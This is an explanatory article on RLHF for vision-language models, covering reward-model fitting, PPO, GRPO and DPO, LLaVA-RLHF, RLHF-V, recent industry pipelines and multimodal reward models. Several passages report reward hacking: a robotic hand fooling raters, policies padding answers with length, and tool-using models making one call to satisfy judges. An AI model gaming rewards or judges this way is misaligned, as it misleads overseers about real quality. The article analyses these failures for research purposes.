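# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for vision-language models, and why it needs reliable reward models

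## What is RLHF, and what changes when the model sees an image?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI models on people's judgements of their output. People compare a model's answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games so that they didn't have to write a formula for good performance. By 2022 it was a central step in turning language models into assistants, and in 2023 researchers applied it to models that take images as well as text.

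A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. Most such models have three parts. An image encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each patch of the image. A connector, often a small neural network, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and text together and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

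Vision-language models hallucinate, which in this literature means that their answers include statements the image does not support. For example, suppose a photograph shows a bowl of apples on a kitchen table. Asked what is on the table, the model may mention the bowl, the apples and a knife that isn't there. Kitchen tables in the training text often have knives on them, which makes the sentence likely. It is also fluent, so a reader without the photograph would have no reason to doubt it.

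Text-only models have the same fault, and there was already some evidence that RLHF reduces it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only information from the input, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. InstructGPT was also trained on human-written examples before RLHF, so the drop isn't due to RLHF alone.

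### Collecting preference pairs

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This differs from learning to answer a user well, a goal that is often impossible to write as a formula. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives humour as an example. Nobody has a precise criterion for a funny answer, but people can tell which of two answers is funnier. RLHF assumes that a numerical score underlies such choices and that a neural network can approximate it.

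RLHF usually starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. This model generates several answers to the same prompt, and a human labeller ranks them. Every two answers in the ranking form a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same input (for a vision-language model, the same image and question) and a label marking the better one. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors did the labelling. They ranked between four and nine answers for each of some 33,000 prompts, so one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.

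Labellers don't always agree. In Ouyang and colleagues' team, two labellers gave the same verdict about 73% of the time. The labels are also relative. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Both answers in a pair may contain a hallucination, and the label won't indicate this.

### Fitting the reward model

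The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for each answer. To get from pairs to numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to input $x$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

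Suppose the accurate description of the kitchen table scores 1.2 and the one with the invented knife scores 0.2. Then $e^{1.2} \approx 3.32$ and $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the accurate description is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or about 0.73, so roughly one labeller in four would pick the description with the knife.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the label favours the honest description and 1.31 if it favours the one with the knife. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other.

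The formula uses only the difference between scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and nothing in the training makes scores for different questions comparable. A high score indicates that the model ranks an answer above others to the same input, but the answer may still be false.

### Training the policy

The model in training goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the action is the answer, so the policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over answers. Training looks for the policy that maximises

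$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The left term is the expected reward, and the right term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely generate. The strength of the penalty is set by $\beta$.

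*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers close to the kinds that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. So $\beta$ partly reflects how much a developer trusts the reward model. For example, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods for text models, generally used $\beta = 0.05$ but lowered it to 0.0325 for its larger reward models, on the grounds that better reward models are harder to over-optimise against.

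The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. An answer that the starting model would never write stays at zero probability, whatever its reward.

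It is worth putting numbers into this, because the exponential is harsh on small errors. Suppose only two answers are possible, the honest description with a starting probability of 99% and the one with the knife at 1%. Suppose also that the reward model errs slightly and scores the knife 0.3 higher. In Bradley–Terry terms that is a weak opinion, a predicted preference of 57 to 43. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of the knife rise by a factor of $e^{6}$, about 403, and the optimal policy mentions the knife 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is only 1.8, and the knife stays below 2%. Of course the larger $\beta$ would also have held back a correction that the reward model got right. (These are properties of the optimum. A real training run may stop well short of it, and the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on how widely the reward model spreads its scores.)

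Nobody can compute the solution directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Developers approach it with one of several algorithms.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, samples answers from the current policy and scores them with the reward model. A separate value model estimates the expected reward at each token. PPO raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the answer does better than predicted and lowers it if the answer does worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set margin from its value at sampling time, which keeps any one batch from changing the policy too much.

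*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Omitting the value model saves memory, but dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences in reward. Four answers scoring 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50 get advantages of 0, +1.4, −1.4 and 0, so a difference that may be noise in the reward model affects the update as much as a real difference in quality.

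Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. They turned the solution above around to express the reward through the policy, $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The two answers share the same $Z$, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that trains the policy on preference pairs directly:

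$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it has become a standard alternative for open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download. Lambert still thinks reinforcement learning works better in practice, but concedes that its advantage is hard to quantify. A developer who uses DPO has no reward model to test, but reliability remains a problem because someone or something still has to decide which answer in each pair is better, and the policy learns from every wrong label.

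Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest. This improves answers if the ranking is good, but a poor ranking can make errors more common. If one answer in ten contains an invented object, 16 independent answers will include at least one such answer 81% of the time. A reward model that scores detailed answers higher, whether or not the details are real, would then pick a hallucinated answer about four times in five.

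### What the image changes

The formulas above are not specific to text. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) write the reward for a vision-language model as $r(v, q, a)$, a function of an image $v$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$, and fit it with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The only formal change is that the input $x$ becomes the pair $(v, q)$.

Whether an answer is right depends on the image. If the question is how many dogs there are, "Two dogs are lying on the grass" is correct for a photograph of two dogs on a lawn but false for a photograph of three. A reward model that ignored the image would give this answer the same score for both photographs, and would do the same with "Three dogs are lying on the grass." It would therefore rank the two answers correctly for one photograph and wrongly for the other. Over a balanced set of such pairs it would do no better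 than chance, though real preference data are seldom so balanced.

Text-only RLHF has a version of this problem. A summary is right or wrong only relative to the document it summarises, so a reward model that ignored the document would be of little use. But the document and the summary are both text, so the reward model can compare them directly. With a photograph, the reward model must first extract the facts from the image, and it can fail at that step even if everything after it works. If it detects three dogs in a photograph of two, it will score "There are three dogs" above "There are two dogs". Grammar, tone and plausibility can't reveal the mistake, because the two sentences differ only in the number.

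Human judges can fail in the same way when they can't see everything. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by rating two-dimensional renderings of its movements. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object. This looked the same as a grasp from the raters' angle, so they rewarded it. Casper and colleagues add that raters can make similar mistakes when they have all the information but lack time, attention or care. That is the more likely problem for a labeller checking a long description against a crowded photograph.

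The robotic hand shows a gap that always exists in RLHF between the quality people care about and the proxy reward, which is the score that training maximises in its place. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving that quality, or while making it worse. The model doesn't need to intend this, because training makes high-scoring answers more probable, and some answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. A vision-language model could hack the reward simply by writing longer descriptions with more objects in them, if the reward model scores detail but can't verify it.

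Training also tends to push the policy towards such errors. Chaudhari and colleagues stress that reward models learn from very limited feedback and assign inaccurate scores to inputs unlike those they learned from. As the policy trains, its answers drift away from the ones that labellers compared, and the scores become less reliable. According to Li and colleagues, this failure on unfamiliar data is how a policy may come to maximise reward at the expense of what people intended. The KL penalty slows the drift, but it depends only on the distance from the starting model, so it penalises a real improvement as much as a hack of the same size. The reward curve also rises in both cases, so a developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model to tell them apart.

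## How was RLHF carried from text models to vision-language models?

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first large vision-language model trained with RLHF. When they used an ordinary reward model, the policy learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers that were no more accurate. Much of their paper is about preventing this.

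### LLaVA-RLHF

The starting point was LLaVA, an open model that connects an image encoder to the language model Vicuna. LLaVA had been trained to discuss images using about 150,000 dialogues written by GPT-4. That version of GPT-4 took only text as input, so it wrote the dialogues from captions and object locations, and sometimes described things that weren't in the image.

Sun and colleagues give a second reason why such training leads to hallucination. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, but the people who write the examples don't know what the model can detect in an image. If an example mentions a distant street sign that the image encoder can't resolve, the model learns to guess. In RLHF, the model gets feedback on its own answers, which can teach it to omit or qualify details it can't detect.

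Before starting RLHF, the team added about 122,000 examples from human-annotated datasets to LLaVA's training data and called the resulting model LLaVA-SFT+. This model generated new answers for 10,000 conversations that the team had held back. Crowdworkers compared two answers at a time and marked the one with fewer hallucinations. If they saw no difference in hallucinations, they chose the more helpful answer. The 10,000 comparisons cost about $3,000.

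The reward model was a 13-billion-parameter copy of LLaVA-SFT+, changed to output a single number and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. PPO then trained policies of 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 72,000 questions. In four passes over these questions, the reward model scored roughly a quarter of a million answers, about 25 for each human comparison it was trained on.

In early experiments the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the reward model having started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, which had the same difficulty relating text to images. If the policy and the reward model both count three dogs in a photograph of two, the reward model will give the wrong answer a high score. Developers of text models had dealt with reward hacking by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. Sun and colleagues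 thought this was too expensive, and doubted that more comparisons would make the reward model much better at reading images.

The reward model received written facts about the image, both in training and when scoring. For most questions, these were five captions that people had written for the photograph. For questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset, they were three written explanations of the correct answer. The policy did not receive this text because it has to answer users whose photographs come without captions.

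With captions, the reward model can do part of its task by comparing the answer with the captions, like checking a summary against a document. This works best when a caption contradicts the answer. A caption such as "a bowl of apples on a kitchen table" doesn't prove that there is no knife, because captions leave things out.

Some of the training questions had a known answer, either yes or no or one of several options. Here a fixed rule added 2 points to the reward for a correct choice. Another rule subtracted 8 points from incomplete answers. To discourage long answers, Sun and colleagues also added a term for length:

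$$c \times \frac{\text{number of tokens in the answer}}{896}.$$

For detailed descriptions, $c$ was −40, so 100 extra tokens lowered the score by about 4.5 points. If the term was added to raw Bradley–Terry scores, the reward model would have to prefer the longer description with a probability of about 99% to offset this. For general questions, $c$ was −10. For questions that call for complex reasoning, it was +2.5, which slightly rewarded length. The term does not depend on accuracy, so a long accurate description gets the same penalty as an equally long invented one.

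Sun and colleagues compared versions of the method on four benchmarks. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning, and POPE asks whether a named object is in the image. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates open-ended answers relative to reference answers by text-only GPT-4, whose rating counts as 100. MMHal-Bench, which the team built for this paper, has 96 questions. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6 for how informative it is and whether it contains a hallucination. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter policy:

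| Training | Reward model | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | none | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with added facts | 13B | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

The larger reward model raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates overall answer quality, by 5.6 points, but left the score on MMHal-Bench, which measures accuracy, unchanged. Only the version with added facts improved on MMHal-Bench. That version combined the captions with the reward for correct options, so the comparison doesn't show how much the captions alone contributed.

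Even the gain on MMHal-Bench may not mean fewer hallucinations. An answer with a hallucination can still earn 2 points if it is very informative, and 0 if it isn't, so the average can rise while the number of hallucinations stays the same. That is roughly what happened. RLHF raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 2.43 to 2.53, but the share of answers with a hallucination went from 55% to 57%. For the smaller model it went from 67% to 68%. With 96 questions these changes amount to one or two answers, so it's fair to say that RLHF left the rate where it was. The large drop had come earlier, from the extra supervised data, which took the larger model from 84% to 55%. (The starting figure is inflated, because the team had chosen questions on which the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated.)

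RLHF raised the larger model's score on LLaVA-Bench from 85.2 to 95.6. The score rose by 16 points on complex reasoning and by 7 or 8 on conversation and detailed description. Complex reasoning was also the category where long answers earned a bonus, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges may favour long answers. Some of this gain could therefore be due to length.

### RLHF-V: correcting the wrong words

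In *RLHF-V* (2023), Yu, Yao and colleagues argued that ranking whole answers is a poor way to collect feedback on long descriptions. One description may mention a knife that isn't in the image while another gives the wrong number of apples, and annotators often can't agree on which is better. Even when they agree, the label doesn't indicate which words were wrong.

Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into the quality people care about, random variation in wording, and superficial features that happen to correlate with the label. Random variation means more data are needed, and learning from the superficial features can lead to reward hacking. For example, if preferred answers tend to use certain words, a model may learn to use those words without becoming more accurate.

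They therefore asked annotators to correct only the wrong segments of an answer. The original and the corrected version form a preference pair that differs only in those segments. If the original mentions "a bowl of apples and a knife", the correction deletes "and a knife" and leaves the rest unchanged. The team collected corrections for 1,400 prompts, using answers from Muffin, the vision-language model they wanted to improve. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

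For training, Yu and colleagues modified DPO. The usual loss computes the log-probability of an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, all with equal weight. Their version gives corrected tokens more weight:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|.$$

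Here $y_u$ are the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the corrected ones, and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before token $i$. The result replaces the log-probabilities in the DPO loss. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5. If 4 of 40 tokens were corrected, they would carry 20/56 (36%) of the weight instead of 10%. Dividing by $N$ prevents longer answers from getting higher scores.

The paper's abstract reports that RLHF-V reduced the hallucination rate by 34.8%, which is a relative reduction in object hallucinations only. On a test of 146 questions, human raters found object hallucinations in 33.6% of Muffin's answers (49) and 21.9% of RLHF-V's (32). The share of answers with a hallucination of any type fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 26%.

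The new loss accounts for little of this reduction. With ordinary DPO on the same corrections, 57.5% of answers contained a hallucination, only three answers more than with the weighted loss. Supervised fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of human-labelled questions about images, achieved half of the total reduction without any preference data, lowering the rate from 74.7% to 65.1%. This fine-tuning did not reduce object hallucinations, which fell because of the corrections.

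Yu and colleagues also trained their model, Muffin, on 2,200 whole-answer comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. About 200 corrections were enough to match the result. This is good evidence that corrections use annotators' time well, but the test wasn't entirely even. The corrections were made to Muffin's own answers, while the comparisons came from a different model and so covered mistakes that Muffin might rarely make.

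The kitchen example from the previous section matches a pattern in the RLHF-V paper's data. The paper measured how often models hallucinated the ten most common objects in kitchen photographs, including knives. LLaVA 1.5, a later version of LLaVA, hallucinated them at a rate of 18.9% across all test images and 23.9% in kitchen images. RLHF-V's rates were 3.8% and 5.9%. After training on corrections, RLHF-V relied less on what a kitchen usually contains.

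Another of their experiments supports Sun and colleagues' argument about imitation. They fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions written by GPT-4V, a much stronger vision-language model. Their model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. It had learned to write in as much detail as GPT-4V but couldn't perceive as much.

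RLHF-V's results on LLaVA-Bench only partly support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the improvement did not reduce helpfulness. RLHF-V scored higher than Muffin for conversation (93.1 against 89.3) but lower for detailed description (75.3 against 79.7) and complex reasoning (91.6 against 97.7).

The two teams also disagreed about whether GPT-4 could reliably judge hallucinations. Sun and colleagues used it as the judge on MMHal-Bench. Because it couldn't process images, they gave it a list of the objects in each image and a human-written answer. They found that its judgements of two models matched human judgements in 94% of cases. Yu and colleagues considered GPT-4 unreliable because the object lists were incomplete, so they used human raters, who found hallucinations in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers, compared with 57% in the GPT-4 evaluation. An automated judge that misses hallucinations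 in a benchmark would also miss them as a reward model, and the policy could learn to produce the kinds it misses.

### Why DPO replaced PPO in many projects

Many later projects on open vision-language models also chose DPO, largely because PPO takes a lot of memory and time. Sun and colleagues had to keep four models in memory: the policy, its original version, the reward model and the value model. The first two had 7 billion parameters each and the other two had 13 billion each, so all four would total 40 billion if stored separately. To fit everything on one GPU, the team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. PPO is also slow because it has to generate new answers throughout training.

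DPO needs only the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, and it learns from existing answers. Training RLHF-V took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. Yu and colleagues describe DPO as more stable than traditional RLHF for vision-language models, though they did not compare it with PPO on their own data.

DPO still needs labelled pairs. In RLHF-V, annotators provided them by correcting errors in the model's responses. Yu and colleagues planned to collect preferences from vision-language models once these became reliable enough, and later datasets did use AI-generated labels. With such labels, a model judges the responses before training instead of during it, and its errors become wrong labels in the training data.

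In PPO, the policy keeps producing new answers and can come across ones that the reward model overrates. Standard DPO uses fixed preference pairs, so the policy can't search for such answers, but it also gets no feedback on new mistakes it develops during training. A reward model can provide this feedback if it remains accurate on the new answers.

Explicit reward models have since returned, often as generative judges, which generate their verdicts as text. *Generative RLHF-V* (2025) describes one such judge. *MSRL* (2026) describes another, designed around the shortage of human comparisons for answers about images. It is trained first on text-only comparisons, which are plentiful, then on caption-based tasks, and finally on the limited data with images. Captions link images to text here, as they did in LLaVA-RLHF.

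### Training pipelines in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, developers were combining learned rewards with rule-checked ones, where a program tests the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution. Rule-checked rewards remove the need to train a reward model, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). DeepSeek-R1, a text model for reasoning, had made them prominent. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided neural reward models on tasks with checkable answers because of reward hacking, and regarded tasks without a reliable check as an unsolved problem.

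Four developers have described how they applied RLHF to vision-language models: ByteDance in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), Zhipu AI in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), Alibaba in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) and StepFun in the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026).

| Report | Where rules set the reward | Where a model sets the reward | Reward errors discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
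| *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* | Final answers that a rule can verify | RLHF with a generative judge that compares two answers | Preference for an answer because of its position; learning the pattern of artificial edits |
| *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* | Separate checks for each type of task | Some checks of format and style | Shortcuts that exploit coarse or incomplete rewards |
| *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | The reasoning stage; format and instructions in the general stage | Open-ended tasks in the general stage | Exploiting ambiguities in a learned reward; making only one tool call |
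| *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* | Locating objects in an image | Checking other known answers; a separate RLHF stage for open-ended tasks | Invented references, overconfidence and mixed languages |

STEP3-VL-10B has the clearest division into stages. StepFun used PPO throughout, starting with 600 iterations on tasks with known answers. It then ran 300 iterations of RLHF on open-ended prompts, after removing every question with a definite answer. In each RLHF iteration, the policy generated eight answers to each of 512 prompts, so the reward model scored about 1.2 million answers. The last 500 iterations returned to tasks with known answers and trained the model to combine several lines of reasoning.

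Alibaba likewise began with a reasoning stage for Qwen3-VL, which covered mathematics, coding, puzzles and locating objects in images. Rules or code verified every solution. A general stage followed, with tasks such as captioning, reading documents and answering questions about images. Alibaba scored these answers with a combination of rules and two of its own models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Qwen3. Part of this stage targeted mistakes the model makes when it relies on what it has learned to expect instead of the image. Alibaba had it count objects that appear in counterintuitive numbers and read difficult clocks, tasks whose answers a rule can check.

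Rules and learned judges are less separate than the names of the stages suggest. A simple rule often rejects correct answers because they are written differently from the reference answer. In the GLM report's example, "43" and "43.0" are equal in a mathematics problem but not when the task is to copy text from an image. Zhipu AI therefore wrote separate checks for different types of task. StepFun used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge whether most answers in its "verifiable" stage were correct, which it found more robust than matching text. The model also penalised correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. StepFun kept only questions on which four checks by GPT-OSS-120B agreed, though all four could repeat the same mistake because they came from the same model.

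Later developers also kept Sun and colleagues' idea of giving the reward model information that the policy lacks. ByteDance gave its judge a reference answer, either the known solution or the best of several answers from an earlier version of the model. Alibaba's judges scored answers against a reference too, and StepFun's reward model compared each answer with one from a stronger model.

A reference answer makes judging easier, particularly for a text-only judge such as Qwen3, but it also limits what the judge can detect. If a stronger model wrote the reference and hallucinated a knife, a text-only judge can't check the image and may mark down an answer that correctly leaves the knife out.

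Alibaba reports a case of reward hacking in models it was training to use tools while examining an image, for example to look at part of it more closely. One judge scored the final answer and another scored the reasoning. In early experiments, models tended to make a single tool call however difficult the task was, because this was enough to satisfy both judges. Alibaba added a third reward that compared the number of calls with a target. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which judged the reasoning, had also estimated the target beforehand, so the correction relied on one of the two judges whose weakness it was meant to offset.

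During RLHF, StepFun gave zero reward to answers with an invented reference or link, and penalized unjustified certainty and replies in the wrong language. Like the length term in LLaVA-RLHF, these penalties cover only faults that developers have thought of.

ByteDance gives the most detailed account of how its reward model was trained. Annotators compared several answers on a five-point scale and marked and explained hallucinations and other problems. To save time, they started from the latest reward model's ranking of the answers. ByteDance says this made the annotations more consistent and objective. Starting from the model's ranking could also lead annotators to accept its mistakes, which would then enter the training data for the next version.

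When creating synthetic preference data, ByteDance avoided the common method of inserting errors into good answers, because a reward model tends to learn the pattern of the edits. Corrections like those in RLHF-V may have the same weakness. Although people are fixing a model's own errors, their edits may also leave patterns in the corrected answers.

Later work still relies on large models as judges. *V-Rubrics* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter policy on about 50,000 examples, each with a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A 235-billion-parameter model checks the policy's answers against these criteria and sets the reward. Checking each criterion should be easier than judging a whole answer at once, but the reward still depends on the judge's accuracy.

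Zhipu AI recommends that developers test the reward system on each type of task by writing test cases that resemble the model's actual answers, checking whether the reward is correct, and revising the system where it isn't. Alibaba and StepFun explain in their reports why they chose their judges, but their descriptions of the reward systems don't include the judges' error rates.

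## How is a reward model for images and text built?

Most reward models for images and text start out as ordinary vision-language models, which developers then change in one of two ways. They can replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, which gives a scalar reward model. Or they can keep that layer and train the model to write a verdict, which gives a generative judge.

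*LLaVA-Critic*, a paper by Xiong, Wang and colleagues on an open generative judge, includes an example that helps to compare the two. A user asks what can be seen in a photograph of a small train with four red cars. Answer A describes a train with six cars, while Answer B correctly describes four red ones. Both mention the track and the potted plants nearby, and both claim that the train is moving.

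### Scalar reward models

In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a scalar model of the same name, with 7 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B. To score answer A, the model processes the photograph, the question and the answer together. At the answer's last token, it computes a vector of 3,584 numbers, called the hidden state, which it would normally use to predict the next word. Wang and colleagues replaced the layer that makes this prediction with a linear layer, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the score.

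The model then does the same for answer B. If A scored −0.4 and B scored 1.1, the Bradley–Terry formula would give an 82% probability that a labeller prefers B. The two scores don't show whether B scored higher because of the number of cars. B also mentions a colour, and A repeats itself, so a model that couldn't count the cars might still score B higher.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on about 190,000 preference pairs, some 70% of them with images. They started with three public datasets and removed duplicates, near-duplicates and pairs without a clear winner. They trained a preliminary reward model on the remaining 200,000 pairs and used it to rescore the data. If the preferred answer got a low score, or scored almost the same as the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a new preferred answer. They also added human-labelled comparisons of answers to mathematics and science problems. The rewriting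 makes the pairs clearer, but because GPT-4o wrote many of the preferred answers, a reward model could learn to recognise its style.

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, used the same basic design with a different base model, their own InternLM-XComposer2.5. Their score comes from the average of the hidden states of all tokens instead of the last one. (This choice seems to matter little. In a later test on another model, the two versions were 0.2 percentage points apart.)

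Zang and colleagues combined public preference datasets with new pairs of answers on documents, mathematics, instruction following and video. For the new pairs, they used existing example answers as the preferred ones and had InternLM-XComposer2.5 generate alternatives. For general questions and documents, GPT-4o picked out alternatives that were worse than the example. For mathematics and instruction following, a program checked the alternatives against known solutions.

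Zang and colleagues also removed pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to equate length with quality. A policy trained with PPO got better benchmark results when they left this filter out, which they attributed to the benchmarks' GPT-4o judges overrating long answers. They kept the filter, and PPO still improved the policy's instruction following and open-ended conversation.

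Both teams tested their reward models on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,250 answer pairs in which the reward model has to pick the better answer. The scores quoted in this section are averages over its three categories. Prompted as a judge without further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.5% in Wang and colleagues' test, which is about what guessing would achieve. Skywork-VL Reward scored 69.0% and InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward 68.6%. The similar averages hide large differences:

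| Reward model | General questions | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | 80.3 | 65.3 | 60.4 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 |

The two models share a design, so these differences must come mostly from their data and base models. A developer who wants to reduce hallucinations would do better with Skywork-VL Reward, but couldn't learn this from the average alone.

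Both teams froze the image encoder, so training changed how the model uses visual information but not what information it receives. If the encoder doesn't distinguish four small cars from six, the reward model can't learn to do so from any number of preference pairs.

### Generative judges

A generative judge gets the photograph, the question, one or more answers and written instructions for judging them. In pointwise mode, LLaVA-Critic rates a single answer, for example from 0 to 100, and explains the rating. In pairwise mode, it compares two answers and explains which is better.

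In the train example, the pairwise verdict in the training data is that B is better because it gives the right number of cars. The explanation also mentions that A is repetitive. The pointwise rating of B is 85 out of 100, with a comment that the train is stationary, not moving as B claims. The pairwise verdict leaves out this mistake, which doesn't help to choose between the answers because both make it.

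Xiong and colleagues built LLaVA-Critic by fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model, to reproduce the judgements and explanations in about 113,000 such examples, covering 46,000 images. Roughly 73,000 were pointwise, and GPT-4o wrote their ratings and explanations, following the judging instructions of seven existing benchmarks. The other 40,000 were pairwise. A dataset rated by GPT-4V supplied 25,000 of these, including 5,000 ties, and the human feedback collected for LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V supplied 15,000. The pairs already had preference labels, so GPT-4o only had to add a reason for each.

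GPT-4o wrote the reasons after annotators had chosen the labels, so it had to justify each label even if the label was wrong or the annotator had preferred the answer for a different reason. A judge trained on these examples learns to write plausible explanations, which may not be the reasons behind its verdicts.

LLaVA-Critic can also supply preference pairs for DPO. The policy writes several answers to a question, and LLaVA-Critic compares every pair of answers in both orders, scoring each answer. An answer's reward is the sum of its scores across these comparisons minus the sum of its opponents' scores. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards form the preference pair. Xiong and colleagues found that this improved the policy more than preferences from LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, which was trained on human comparisons. They also report that LLaVA-Critic's ratings agree closely with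 GPT-4o's, but this is less impressive because GPT-4o wrote most of the ratings LLaVA-Critic was trained on.

### Judges trained to reason before the verdict

Fine-tuning teaches a judge to imitate written explanations. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning, with the judge as the policy. The judge writes its own reasoning about each preference pair, and a simple rule rewards it when its verdict matches the known preference.

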